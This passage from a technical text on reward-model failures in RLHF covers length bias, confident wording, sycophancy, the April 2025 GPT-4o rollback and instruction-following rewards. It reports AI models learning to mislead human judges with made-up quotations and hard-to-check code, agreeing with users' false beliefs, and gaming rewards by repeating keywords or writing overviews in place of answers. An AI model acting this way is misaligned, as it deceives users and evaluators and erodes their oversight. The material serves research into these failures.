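An unhelpful response can get a high score for two reasons. In a *misreading*, the reward model gives a high score to a response that its labelers would reject. In a *judging error*, the labelers themselves prefer the wrong response, and the reward model learns their preference accurately. The odd summary about the man who wanted to learn gymnastics was a misreading, since labelers disliked such summaries when they saw them. It is a judging error when a labeler prefers an answer because they believe a statistic it made up.

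Larger reward models and more comparisons should reduce errors in predicting the judges' preferences. They don't correct the judges' own mistakes, and a more accurate reward model may reproduce those mistakes more faithfully. Gao and colleagues' experiments could detect only prediction errors, because they treated the gold model's scores as the truth. To tell the two kinds of error apart, researchers have to show high-scoring responses to people like the original judges. If these people reject the responses, the reward model has predicted their preferences wrongly. If they approve but a more careful check finds the responses wrong, the judges are at fault. Many real biases combine the two, with the reward model exaggerating a mild preference of the judges.

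### Length

Responses usually get longer during RLHF. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the reward gained through PPO came from the extra length. The study trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets: WebGPT, in which people compared long answers to questions; Stack, in which preferences came from votes on technical question-and-answer sites; and RLCD, in which a language model wrote both responses and was told to make one worse.

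The researchers grouped responses by length into 20-token ranges and compared the average reward before and after PPO within each group. Any gain within a group has to come from something other than length.

| Dataset | Average tokens before PPO | Average tokens after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Same share with a stronger KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% | 15% |
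| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53% | 57% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% | 19% |

The 2% for WebGPT is unreliable because the responses from before and after PPO overlapped little in length. The run with the stronger penalty had more overlap, so 15% is probably the better estimate. On Stack, the supervised model's responses were already close to the length limit, so PPO could gain little by making them longer.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

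$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

Here $L$ is a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. Language models prompted to imitate human judges preferred the policy trained on this length-only reward to the supervised model 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Policies trained on learned reward models, which were fit to tens of thousands of comparisons, did about as well by this test, winning 58%, 58% and 63% of the time.

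Even if the simulated judges favor long answers, that can't fully explain the result. Picking the longest of eight samples from the supervised model gave even longer responses on WebGPT and RLCD, but these won only 48% and 52% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty explains the difference. Repetitive padding is unlikely under the starting model, so a policy trained to write more while staying close to that model may add detail instead. Without the penalty, the length-only policies won only 53% of the time on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

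The length bias seems to come partly from the judges and partly from the reward models. The longer response was preferred in 55.7% of WebGPT's comparisons, 59.6% of Stack's and 63.1% of RLCD's, so the data favors length a little. But among eight responses to the same WebGPT prompt, the reward model's scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. If scores and lengths followed bell curves, that model would score the longer of two responses higher about 76% of the time. The two figures come from different sets of responses, but a gap of 20 points suggests that most of the WebGPT reward model's length bias did not come from its judges' preferences. The same calculation gives 69% for Stack and 73% for RLCD, so those reward models exaggerated the preference for length less.

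The training records suggest how this happens. The reward models stayed close to 50% confidence on most comparisons, apparently because those comparisons were too hard to learn. They became confident mostly on comparisons where the longer response had won, and their confident mistakes were mostly on comparisons where the shorter response had won.

No correction that Singhal and colleagues tried worked on all three datasets. One correction dropped comparisons until longer and shorter responses won equally often. This worked well on Stack, where the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09. The new policy there wrote shorter responses than the supervised model, yet beat standard PPO 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the resulting reward model was right only 52.6% of the time. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed.

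Another correction added comparisons in which a response to the right prompt beats a response to a different one. This lowered the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.43 without hurting accuracy, but the resulting policies beat standard PPO only on Stack. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward during PPO often stopped training from raising the reward at all.

Length was still inflating results in 2026, when part of the R2M method's gain on AlpacaEval 2 disappeared once scores were corrected for length. Correcting scores is easier than correcting the training. In the 2024 study of direct preference optimization, correcting for length during training didn't prevent over-optimisation.

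### Confident wording

People checking a response for errors are also influenced by how sure it sounds. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers marked specific errors in the texts, and another rated overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the ratings most, much more than factual errors or misstatements of the source text did.

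The researchers then added hidden instructions that changed the tone of the responses. One told the model to answer cautiously, as if it didn't know the topic, and another told it to answer authoritatively and persuasively. They also checked a sample of responses themselves. This table shows how many responses each group marked as factually wrong, leaving out refusals:

| Hidden instruction | Marked wrong by crowdworkers | Marked wrong by the researchers |
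|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Although the crowdworkers had been told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, they marked the fewest errors in the responses where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 responses for each instruction, so the differences among their own figures could be partly chance, and they concede that they weren't strictly unbiased. But the gap between the crowdworkers' figures and the researchers' is too large for chance to explain, at least for the confident responses.

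A reward model that predicted these crowdworkers' judgments perfectly would still miss confident mistakes, because the crowdworkers miss them too. Part of the length bias also comes from human judgments, since Hosking and colleagues found that quality ratings rose with length until the responses began to repeat themselves.

The evidence that RLHF makes models sound more confident is weaker. Ratings of assertiveness and quality correlated at 0.68, but good answers may simply sound more assertive. At the same quality rating, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat was more assertive than the other models. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because the models differed in many other ways. InstructGPT's hedging suggests that labelers can also be steered toward less confident answers.

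### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

If judges miss confident mistakes, a policy trained on their preferences might get better at making such mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using human judges and two tasks with known answers.

The first task used two-choice questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model picked an answer and argued for it. The researchers trained one version with PPO against a reward model trained on human judgments of such arguments. They trained another against a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two models. Thirty-five people hired through Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct.

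The second task was to write programs. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This rule imitated human judges, who in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a couple of easy tests. Ten students who knew Python judged the results. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.

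In every case, PPO made the judges more likely to approve of the output but hardly improved its correctness:

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after PPO | Wrong outputs judged correct, before and after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
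| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Guessing between two answers gives an error rate of 50%, so the judges in the first row ended up doing worse than chance. The last column covers only problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in which problems the model failed can't explain the rise.

The judges tried at least as hard when evaluating the trained model. They used the full three minutes on the questions for both models, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Yet about three-quarters of the judges on the question task and 90% of those on the programming task made more mistakes after PPO.

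The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after PPO. Before PPO, the invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. Afterwards it was more plausible, including made-up quotations full of statistics, and the model's arguments were more consistent. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer helper functions, and its wrong programs could pass every test a judge wrote. In one published example, the trained model's program passed all the judge's tests but only 26.8% of the problem's full set, while the untrained model's program failed the judge's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

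When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correctness itself, the models got more answers right, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. How often PPO produces misleading answers therefore depends on the reward.

These are mostly judging errors, since real people approved of the wrong answers. The first row of the table is less clear because its reward model was trained on judgments from people with no time limit, who might have rejected arguments that fooled someone with three minutes. In that case, the reward model would have wrongly predicted what those people would approve of, and only happened to match the judgments of people in a hurry.

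The experiment has other limits. It used small models and only two kinds of task, and judges gave a verdict on one output at a time instead of comparing two. The programming result also didn't involve a learned reward model, although the two-test rule matched the judges' verdicts almost as well as the judges matched one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). The study shows that ordinary training can make wrong answers harder to catch, but the size of the effect would probably change if the judges had more time or better tools.

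### Agreeing with the user

A response can also get a higher rating by agreeing with a user who is wrong, which is one form of *sycophancy*. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested: two versions of Claude, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2-Chat. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When a user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Llama 2-Chat's accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

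"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" examined whether human preferences encourage sycophancy, using 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 described how the two responses in each comparison differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. A Bradley-Terry model that scored responses as a weighted sum of these features correctly predicted the labelers' choices 71.3% of the time, about as often as Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

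Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which response labelers preferred. Labelers also favored truthful responses. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, so labelers favored agreement only mildly.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 prompts, each of which stated a common misconception and asked for a comment. The reward model preferred a persuasive response that agreed with the user to a bare correction 95% of the time. This figure exaggerates the problem, because the researchers had used a similar reward model to pick each agreeing response from 4,096 samples, whereas the corrections were human-written and gave no details. The reward model usually preferred corrections that explained the mistake to the agreeing responses, but on the hardest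 misconceptions it still preferred the agreeing response 45% of the time.

Crowdworkers given the same choices without internet access also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They weren't the users who held the misconceptions, so flattery can't explain their mistakes. They probably couldn't tell which response was right, which would make this the same kind of judging error that Wen and colleagues found.

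When the researchers opened each conversation with a request for truthful answers, the same reward model consistently selected less sycophantic responses. It could apparently detect many sycophantic answers but didn't penalise them enough by default.

Optimising against the ordinary reward model had mixed effects. Choosing the best of up to 32 samples reduced two kinds of sycophancy: giving in to a user's suggested answer and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often. Sycophancy was already present before that stage began.

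*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) narrows the earlier claim about preference data by comparing preferred and rejected responses in three datasets, including Anthropic's and Chatbot Arena's, and accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. A labeler who prefers agreement with a correct user isn't making a mistake, but a reward model trained on such preferences may overgeneralize and favor agreement even when the user is wrong.

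### When optimisation raises agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training against a reward makes a model agree more with false beliefs. They start from the ideal policy under a KL penalty, which weights each response by $e^{r/\beta}$. Let $b = 1/\beta$, so that a larger $b$ means a weaker penalty and stronger optimisation. (Shapira and colleagues call this quantity $\beta$, the inverse of the usual KL coefficient, so their formulas look different from most others.) Let $A$ be 1 if a response endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. For any prompt, the change in the probability of agreement is

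$$P_{\text{after}}(A=1) - P_{\text{before}}(A=1) = \frac{\text{Cov}\big(A,\, e^{b r}\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{b r}\big]}$$

Both the covariance and the average on the right are taken over the starting model's responses. The denominator is always positive, so the probability of agreement rises exactly when agreement has a positive covariance with the exponentially weighted reward, $e^{br}$. This follows because the new probability of agreement is $\mathbb{E}[A e^{br}] / \mathbb{E}[e^{br}]$, and subtracting the old probability, $\mathbb{E}[A]$, gives the covariance divided by $\mathbb{E}[e^{br}]$.

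Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and says they think it does. The starting model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80%. The reward model scores agreement 1.0 and correction 0.5. With $b = 1$, the weights are 2.72 and 1.65, and their average is $0.2 \times 2.72 + 0.8 \times 1.65 = 1.86$. The covariance is $0.2 \times 2.72 - 0.2 \times 1.86 = 0.17$, and dividing by 1.86 gives 0.09, so agreement rises from 20% to 29%. With $b = 5$, it would reach 75%. InstructGPT's KL coefficient of 0.02 corresponds to $b = 50$, where the ideal policy would almost always agree.

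If there are only two possible responses, optimisation always makes the higher-scoring one more likely. With more responses, a kind of response can become more common despite a lower average score, because the exponential gives extra weight to the highest scores. Suppose the starting model agrees with the user half the time and every agreeing response scores 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and the other 10% score 3. Corrections have a lower average score, 0.3. Under weak optimisation ($b = 0.5$), agreement rises from 50% to 55%. Under strong optimisation ($b = 2$), it falls to 15%, because the few corrections that score 3 receive most of the weight. Agreement can also rise despite a lower average score, if a reward model badly overrates a few flattering responses. Average scores therefore reliably predict which kind of response will become more common only when optimisation is weak.

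Shapira and colleagues point out that the effect nearly disappears if the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief, but this holds only for weak optimisation. In the muscle example, if the starting model agreed 1% of the time, the rate would rise to 11% at $b = 5$. At $b = 50$ the ideal policy would agree almost every time, though a real training run might never get that far.

If the Bradley-Terry model fits the labelers' choices exactly, the learned reward is higher on average for agreeing responses than for correcting ones when the labelers' average log-odds of choosing the agreeing response are positive. Winning a majority of comparisons isn't enough. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10% win only 1% of the time. Agreeing responses then win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average score is slightly lower than that of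 corrections, because the responses that rarely win get very low scores.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that agreement bias will be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt judges the responses, since that person may believe the mistake in the prompt. They haven't tested this.

Researchers tested how often reward models score agreement above accuracy. For each of several thousand question-answering prompts, they generated 64 responses that went along with the user and 64 that put accuracy first, then scored them with public reward models of roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on about 30% to 40% of prompts, with little difference between smaller and larger models.

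That share is uncertain. The researchers used different instructions to produce the two groups of responses and didn't control for length or tone, so the reward models may have been responding to the encouraging style of the agreeing responses. Agreement also isn't a mistake for some prompts, such as one that asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue.

The prediction about direction was better supported. Shapira and colleagues sampled several responses from a different language model and picked the highest-scoring one. As the number of samples increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward model had favored agreement and fell on the others. A public model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the supervised model it started from.

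As a remedy, they propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief:

$$r_{\text{new}} = r - \lambda A, \qquad \lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{b}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{br}$ over agreeing responses and $m_0$ is the same average over correcting ones. In the muscle example, $\lambda$ is 0.5, which makes the two scores equal and leaves agreement at 20%. The paper proves that, among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model, this one is closest to the policy ordinary RLHF produces.

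In practice, developers would need a program that detects agreement and knows when the user is wrong, and the policy might learn to exploit that program's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with the penalty. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy in best-of-n sampling by subtracting an agreement signal. (Lists of separate criteria are another way to keep agreeableness from standing in for accuracy.)

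### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's fullest account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The new model generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the good test and trial results, despite the testers' concerns,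 and later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on April 24 and reached all users the next day. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On April 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI is much less certain about the cause. Its "early assessment" is that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may together have made the model sycophantic. It believes these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It had also seen ChatGPT's memory of past conversations make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect. OpenAI reports no experiment that removes one change at a time, so its account doesn't establish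 that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data was responsible, although people often describe the episode that way.

The thumbs data is still a plausible cause, because a click is a different kind of evidence from a labeler's comparison. Unlike a paid labeler, a ChatGPT user usually sees one response, has no written instructions and chooses whether to click. Users know what they meant, which labelers have to guess. But they also hold any mistaken belief in the prompt, and any work or decision the response praises is their own. Shapira and colleagues expect this arrangement to produce the most sycophancy.

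The user trial had the same weakness. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, a model trained on those ratings will do well in a trial that counts them. The expert testers were the only check that didn't depend on user approval or a prepared set of questions.

Users' immediate reactions may also differ from their later ones. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier and shorter statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. On this account, users misjudged the model and might have judged it differently after a week of use. OpenAI has since committed to testing for sycophancy before release and to blocking a launch over behavior problems even when user trials look good.

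### Where sycophancy enters training

Some later models score lower on sycophancy. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70% to 85% lower than its predecessor on the company's tests of sycophancy and of encouraging users' delusions. But open models tested in 2026 were still highly sycophantic, and preference training wasn't the main cause.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. One test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer about mathematics or medicine when the user argues against it. Another measures how often it sides with the user's stated opinion on politics, philosophy or language research. The third scores personal advice for such things as undue validation and failure to challenge the user's assumptions. Higher numbers mean more sycophancy:

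| Test | Model | Before fine-tuning | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Sides with opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
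| Personal advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average, and left it unchanged or lowered it in the other five. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had much larger effects, making the models more sycophantic on opinions and personal advice but less likely to abandon a correct answer. The largest jump after SFT, from 81.8% to 93.5% on opinions, came during OLMo 3's reinforcement learning stage, which uses rewards that a program can check and no preference data.

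Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of the sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activations that corresponds to sycophancy and measured how strongly each dataset activated it. For two of the three models, preference and SFT data scored about the same on average, but there was far more SFT data. For every model, the four highest-scoring datasets were all used in SFT. The researchers call this evidence suggestive because a dataset can activate the direction without causing the behavior.

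These results don't rule out reward models as a source of sycophancy. The three developers used direct preference optimization or a variant of it, so the study didn't test the method used to train InstructGPT and Llama 2-Chat. SFT examples can also reflect preferences from earlier training. According to OpenAI's account of GPT-4o, existing models write some of its example responses. If developers take examples from a model that RLHF has made sycophantic, the new model can learn sycophancy by imitation before it is trained on any comparisons. Yang and colleagues would then measure that sycophancy as arising in SFT, even though it began with human preferences.

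The results fit Shapira and colleagues' formula, which gives only the change from the starting model. SmolLM3 already sided with the user's opinion 91.8% of the time after SFT, so preference training had little room to raise the figure. Their penalty wouldn't have lowered the figure, because it only stops agreement from rising above its starting level.

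## Checking instructions one by one, 2023 to 2026

People can disagree about whether a response flatters the user, but not about whether it stays under 20 words. Suppose a user asks a model to explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in at most 20 words, to include the word "rocket" and to end with a question. Here are two responses:

- **A:** People built a giant rocket and flew for three days through the dark. Then two of them climbed down a ladder and bounced around on the moon like kangaroos!
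- **B:** People flew to the moon in a rocket. They walked around and came home. Would you go?

Response A is livelier. If 70% of labelers choose it as the more helpful response, its Bradley-Terry score is 0.85 higher than B's, and training makes responses like A more likely. But A has 29 words and doesn't end with a question, so it meets only one of the three constraints and gets 0.33 when scored by the share of constraints met. B meets all three and gets 1.

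A labeler who counted the words might well choose B. But the comparison records only the choice, so the reward model has to infer from many such choices that the limit mattered, and it also has to learn to count. Among models trained on overall scores, InstructGPT struggled with instructions that combined several constraints, and Llama 2-Chat dropped earlier instructions until Meta added extra training data (Ghost Attention).

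Counting constraints has an obvious weakness too. The one-word response "Rocket?" meets all three.

There is also more than one way to count. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Failures as Successes*, compare the share of constraints met with an all-or-nothing score. If $I_i$ is 1 when a response meets constraint $i$ and 0 when it doesn't, the two rewards for $n$ constraints are

$$R_{\text{share}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I_i \qquad\qquad R_{\text{all}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} I_i$$

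The all-or-nothing reward is usually 0 on hard prompts. A model that meets each of five constraints 60% of the time, independently, meets all five only 8% of the time. If it writes eight responses to such a prompt, all eight get 0 about half the time, and the policy has nothing to learn from. The share of constraints met gives partial credit but doesn't distinguish one failure from another, so a response that is too long and one that leaves out "rocket" both get 0.67. Zhang and colleagues instead delete the broken constraints from the instruction and train on the failed response as a success at the shorter instruction.

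### How well models detect broken constraints

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on 160 prompts that each included a precise instruction, such as "Answer without the letter u". Each prompt came with four responses, only one of which passed a program that checked whether the instruction was followed. A reward model was correct if it gave that response the highest score, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Among the 21 models with the best overall results, accuracy ranged from 35.0% to 66.3%. The same models scored at least 88% on the benchmark's safety questions and at least 80% on telling on-topic answers from off-topic ones.

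*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used a wider range of instructions, with 5.4 constraints each on average, including constraints on style and situation. People checked most of the 6,011 responses against each constraint, and programs did so where the original benchmarks supplied them. One response ranked above another only if it met every constraint that the other met and at least one more.

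The researchers then compared these rankings with those of 22 judge models using Kendall's rank correlation, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. General language models judged either by checking a list of constraints one at a time or by comparing whole responses. Reward models could only score whole responses.

| Judge | Checking each constraint | Judging whole responses |
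|---|---|---|
| People | 0.755 | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.609 | not reported |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.181 | 0.048 |
| Best dedicated reward model | not applicable | 0.133 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.755 means ordering about 88% of pairs correctly, 0.609 means about 80%, and 0.133 means about 57%, which is close to guessing.

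Wen, Niu and colleagues removed pairs in which the less compliant response was better written or the two differed a lot in style, so polished responses that break the rules, like response A, can't explain the reward models' poor results. Broken constraints apparently had little effect on the reward models' scores even when little else separated the responses. Adherence probably has even less influence on the score in ordinary comparisons, where writing quality varies more.

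The best reward model on IF-RewardBench, Skywork-Reward-V2 with 8 billion parameters, also scored 66.3% on RewardBench 2. The type of constraint may explain the difference between its results on the two benchmarks, since RewardBench 2 adds limits that a program can check, while many of IF-RewardBench's constraints need judgment. Long conversations don't explain it, because the model's correlation was only 0.153 on single-turn instructions.

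Checking constraints separately works better partly because the judge starts with a list of them, while a model comparing whole responses first has to find them in the instruction. Even with the list, judges did worse on subjective constraints, on instructions with many constraints, and on responses from stronger models.

Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Instructions are all you need*, trained policies on the different kinds of reward. Their own reward model is a classifier that estimates the probability that a response meets a single constraint. They trained it without human labels by counting a response written with the constraint in the prompt as meeting it, and a response to the same prompt without that constraint as breaking it. For constraints that a program could check, they used the program.

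The second column below shows each reward's rank correlation with human judgments on 50 instructions with five constraints each. The other columns show how a 7-billion-parameter policy did on three instruction-following tests after training with each reward.

| Reward | Agreement with people | IFEval | CFBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | | 61.7 | 36.0 | 41.7 |
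| Bradley-Terry reward model, 7B | 0.488 | 65.6 | 40.0 | 39.4 |
| Constraint classifier, 7B | 0.612 | 71.7 | 42.0 | 49.1 |
| Judge model checking each constraint, 32B | 0.748 | 72.5 | 46.0 | 51.1 |

The Bradley-Terry model's reward made the policy slightly worse on FollowBench. With four constraints instead of five, the Bradley-Terry model's agreement with people was 0.593, close to the classifier's 0.627. Its single score may therefore become less accurate as constraints are added, though fifty instructions are too few to be sure. The large judge was the most accurate, but it took 37 seconds compared with 0.3 for the classifier, which matters when training needs hundreds of thousands of judgments.

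### Training on verifiers

A few lines of code can check a word limit more reliably than any of these models, and with less compute. IFEval, a 2023 benchmark, has 541 prompts, each with one to three constraints drawn from 25 templates. Each template has a short Python program that checks whether a response meets the constraint. Results are reported as strict and loose scores. The loose score also accepts a response that passes after the program removes its first or last line or some of its formatting, so an introductory "Here is your list" needn't cause a failure.

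By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) argued that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 templates. Their benchmark, IFBench, has 300 prompts and 58 new constraints, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%. The researchers had deliberately picked challenging constraints, so overfitting to IFEval only partly explains the lower scores.

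They also used such checks as a training reward:

1. Take an instruction from a public fine-tuning dataset and append up to five or six constraints, avoiding combinations that contradict each other. The constraints come from IFEval's 25 templates and 29 new ones called IFTrain, none of which appear in IFBench.
2. Sample 16 responses from the policy and run the matching program for each constraint.
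3. Add up the results, with a weight for each constraint, to get the reward.
4. Update the policy with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a variant of PPO that has no value network. It raises the probability of responses that scored above the average for their prompt and lowers the rest.

This training raised the scores of an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had already been through preference training from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench. The IFBench gain shows that the skill carried over to constraints the model had never trained on. The largest improvement was on constraints about individual words, from 7.0 to 48.1.

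Variety in the training data helped. Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints worked better than training on prompts with fewer, even though IFEval's prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench's at most two. Models trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than models trained on the tested range, but models trained on a wider range that included the tested one did as well or better. Direct preference optimization on the same prompts, with the programs choosing the better responses, scored 79.7 on IFEval, compared with 89.7 for GRPO.

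But the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, the automatic test of chat responses, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. GPT-4.1 also rated the model's answers to the underlying requests lower than before. In one published example, the trained model was asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, in at least 972 words and with several unrelated keywords. It repeated the keywords over and over.

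### Checklists for constraints no program can check

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a reward that also covers constraints a program cannot check, such as whether a poem is gloomy or an explanation would make sense to a child. For each of 130,000 prompts from real conversations, a 72-billion-parameter model read responses of varying quality and listed the ways a response could fail. The list consists of yes-or-no questions, each with an importance score from 0 to 100.

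The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, then wrote two responses to each prompt. The large model scored each response from 0 to 100 on every question, and the researchers averaged 25 such scores to reduce noise. If the large model was confident that code could check an item exactly, it also wrote a program, whose verdict (0 or 100) they averaged with the judge's score. With $s_i$ for the score on item $i$ and $w_i$ for its importance, the response's total is

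$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

For example, a response that scores 90 on an item of importance 100 and 30 on an item of importance 50 gets 70 overall. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item and trained the policy on them with direct preference optimization.

Writing the questions after seeing flawed responses worked better than deriving them from the prompt alone. The trained policy met every constraint on 75.3% of FollowBench's prompts with the first method and 72.8% with the second.

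The researchers compared checklists with two well-rated public reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, by using these models to choose the better response in each pair. They also tried the same 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist.

| Benchmark | Before training | Skywork | ArmoRM | Judge without checklist | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (strict) | 72.5 | 68.0 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 72.6 |
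| InFoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard (general chat) | 51.3 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval, corrected for length | 36.2 | 41.5 | 38.1 | 33.4 | 37.1 |

The judge without a checklist did worse than the checklist in every row, so the gain doesn't come simply from using a very large judge. But the paper's title is too broad, because checklists did better on the three tests of constraints while Skywork did better on general chat, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. InFoBench also breaks each instruction into yes-or-no questions, so it closely resembles what the checklist rewarded.

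Skywork picked the better response more often than the checklist did on the original RewardBench, scoring 89.9% against 80.7% on difficult chat prompts. Yet the policy trained with Skywork followed constraints less well than the one trained with the checklist. This fits Razin and colleagues' finding that a reward's accuracy on fixed pairs is a poor predictor of how useful it is in training.

Judges and programs catch different mistakes. On FollowBench, combining them gave 75.3%, compared with 73.6% for programs alone and 73.8% for the judge alone. In one example, the prompt asks for a Spanish translation of a greeting, and one response is a jumble of text in several languages. The program and the judge without a checklist both gave it 100, while the judge with a checklist gave it 0.

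With early versions of the checklist reward, policies sometimes exploited a loophole by writing an overview of the response instead of the response itself. To fix this, the researchers added the same item to every checklist, with the maximum importance, to check whether the response directly addresses the request and suits its context. The method also takes a lot of compute. Grading all the responses took about four days on eight high-end processors. Using 5 judge scores per item instead of 25 cut that time by more than half but made the gains on FollowBench less consistent.

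### Responses that pass the checks and little else

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, October 2026) measured how often this kind of training produces answers like "Rocket?". Programs checked whether each response to IFBench's prompts met the constraints, and language models rated from 1 to 10 how well it answered the request.

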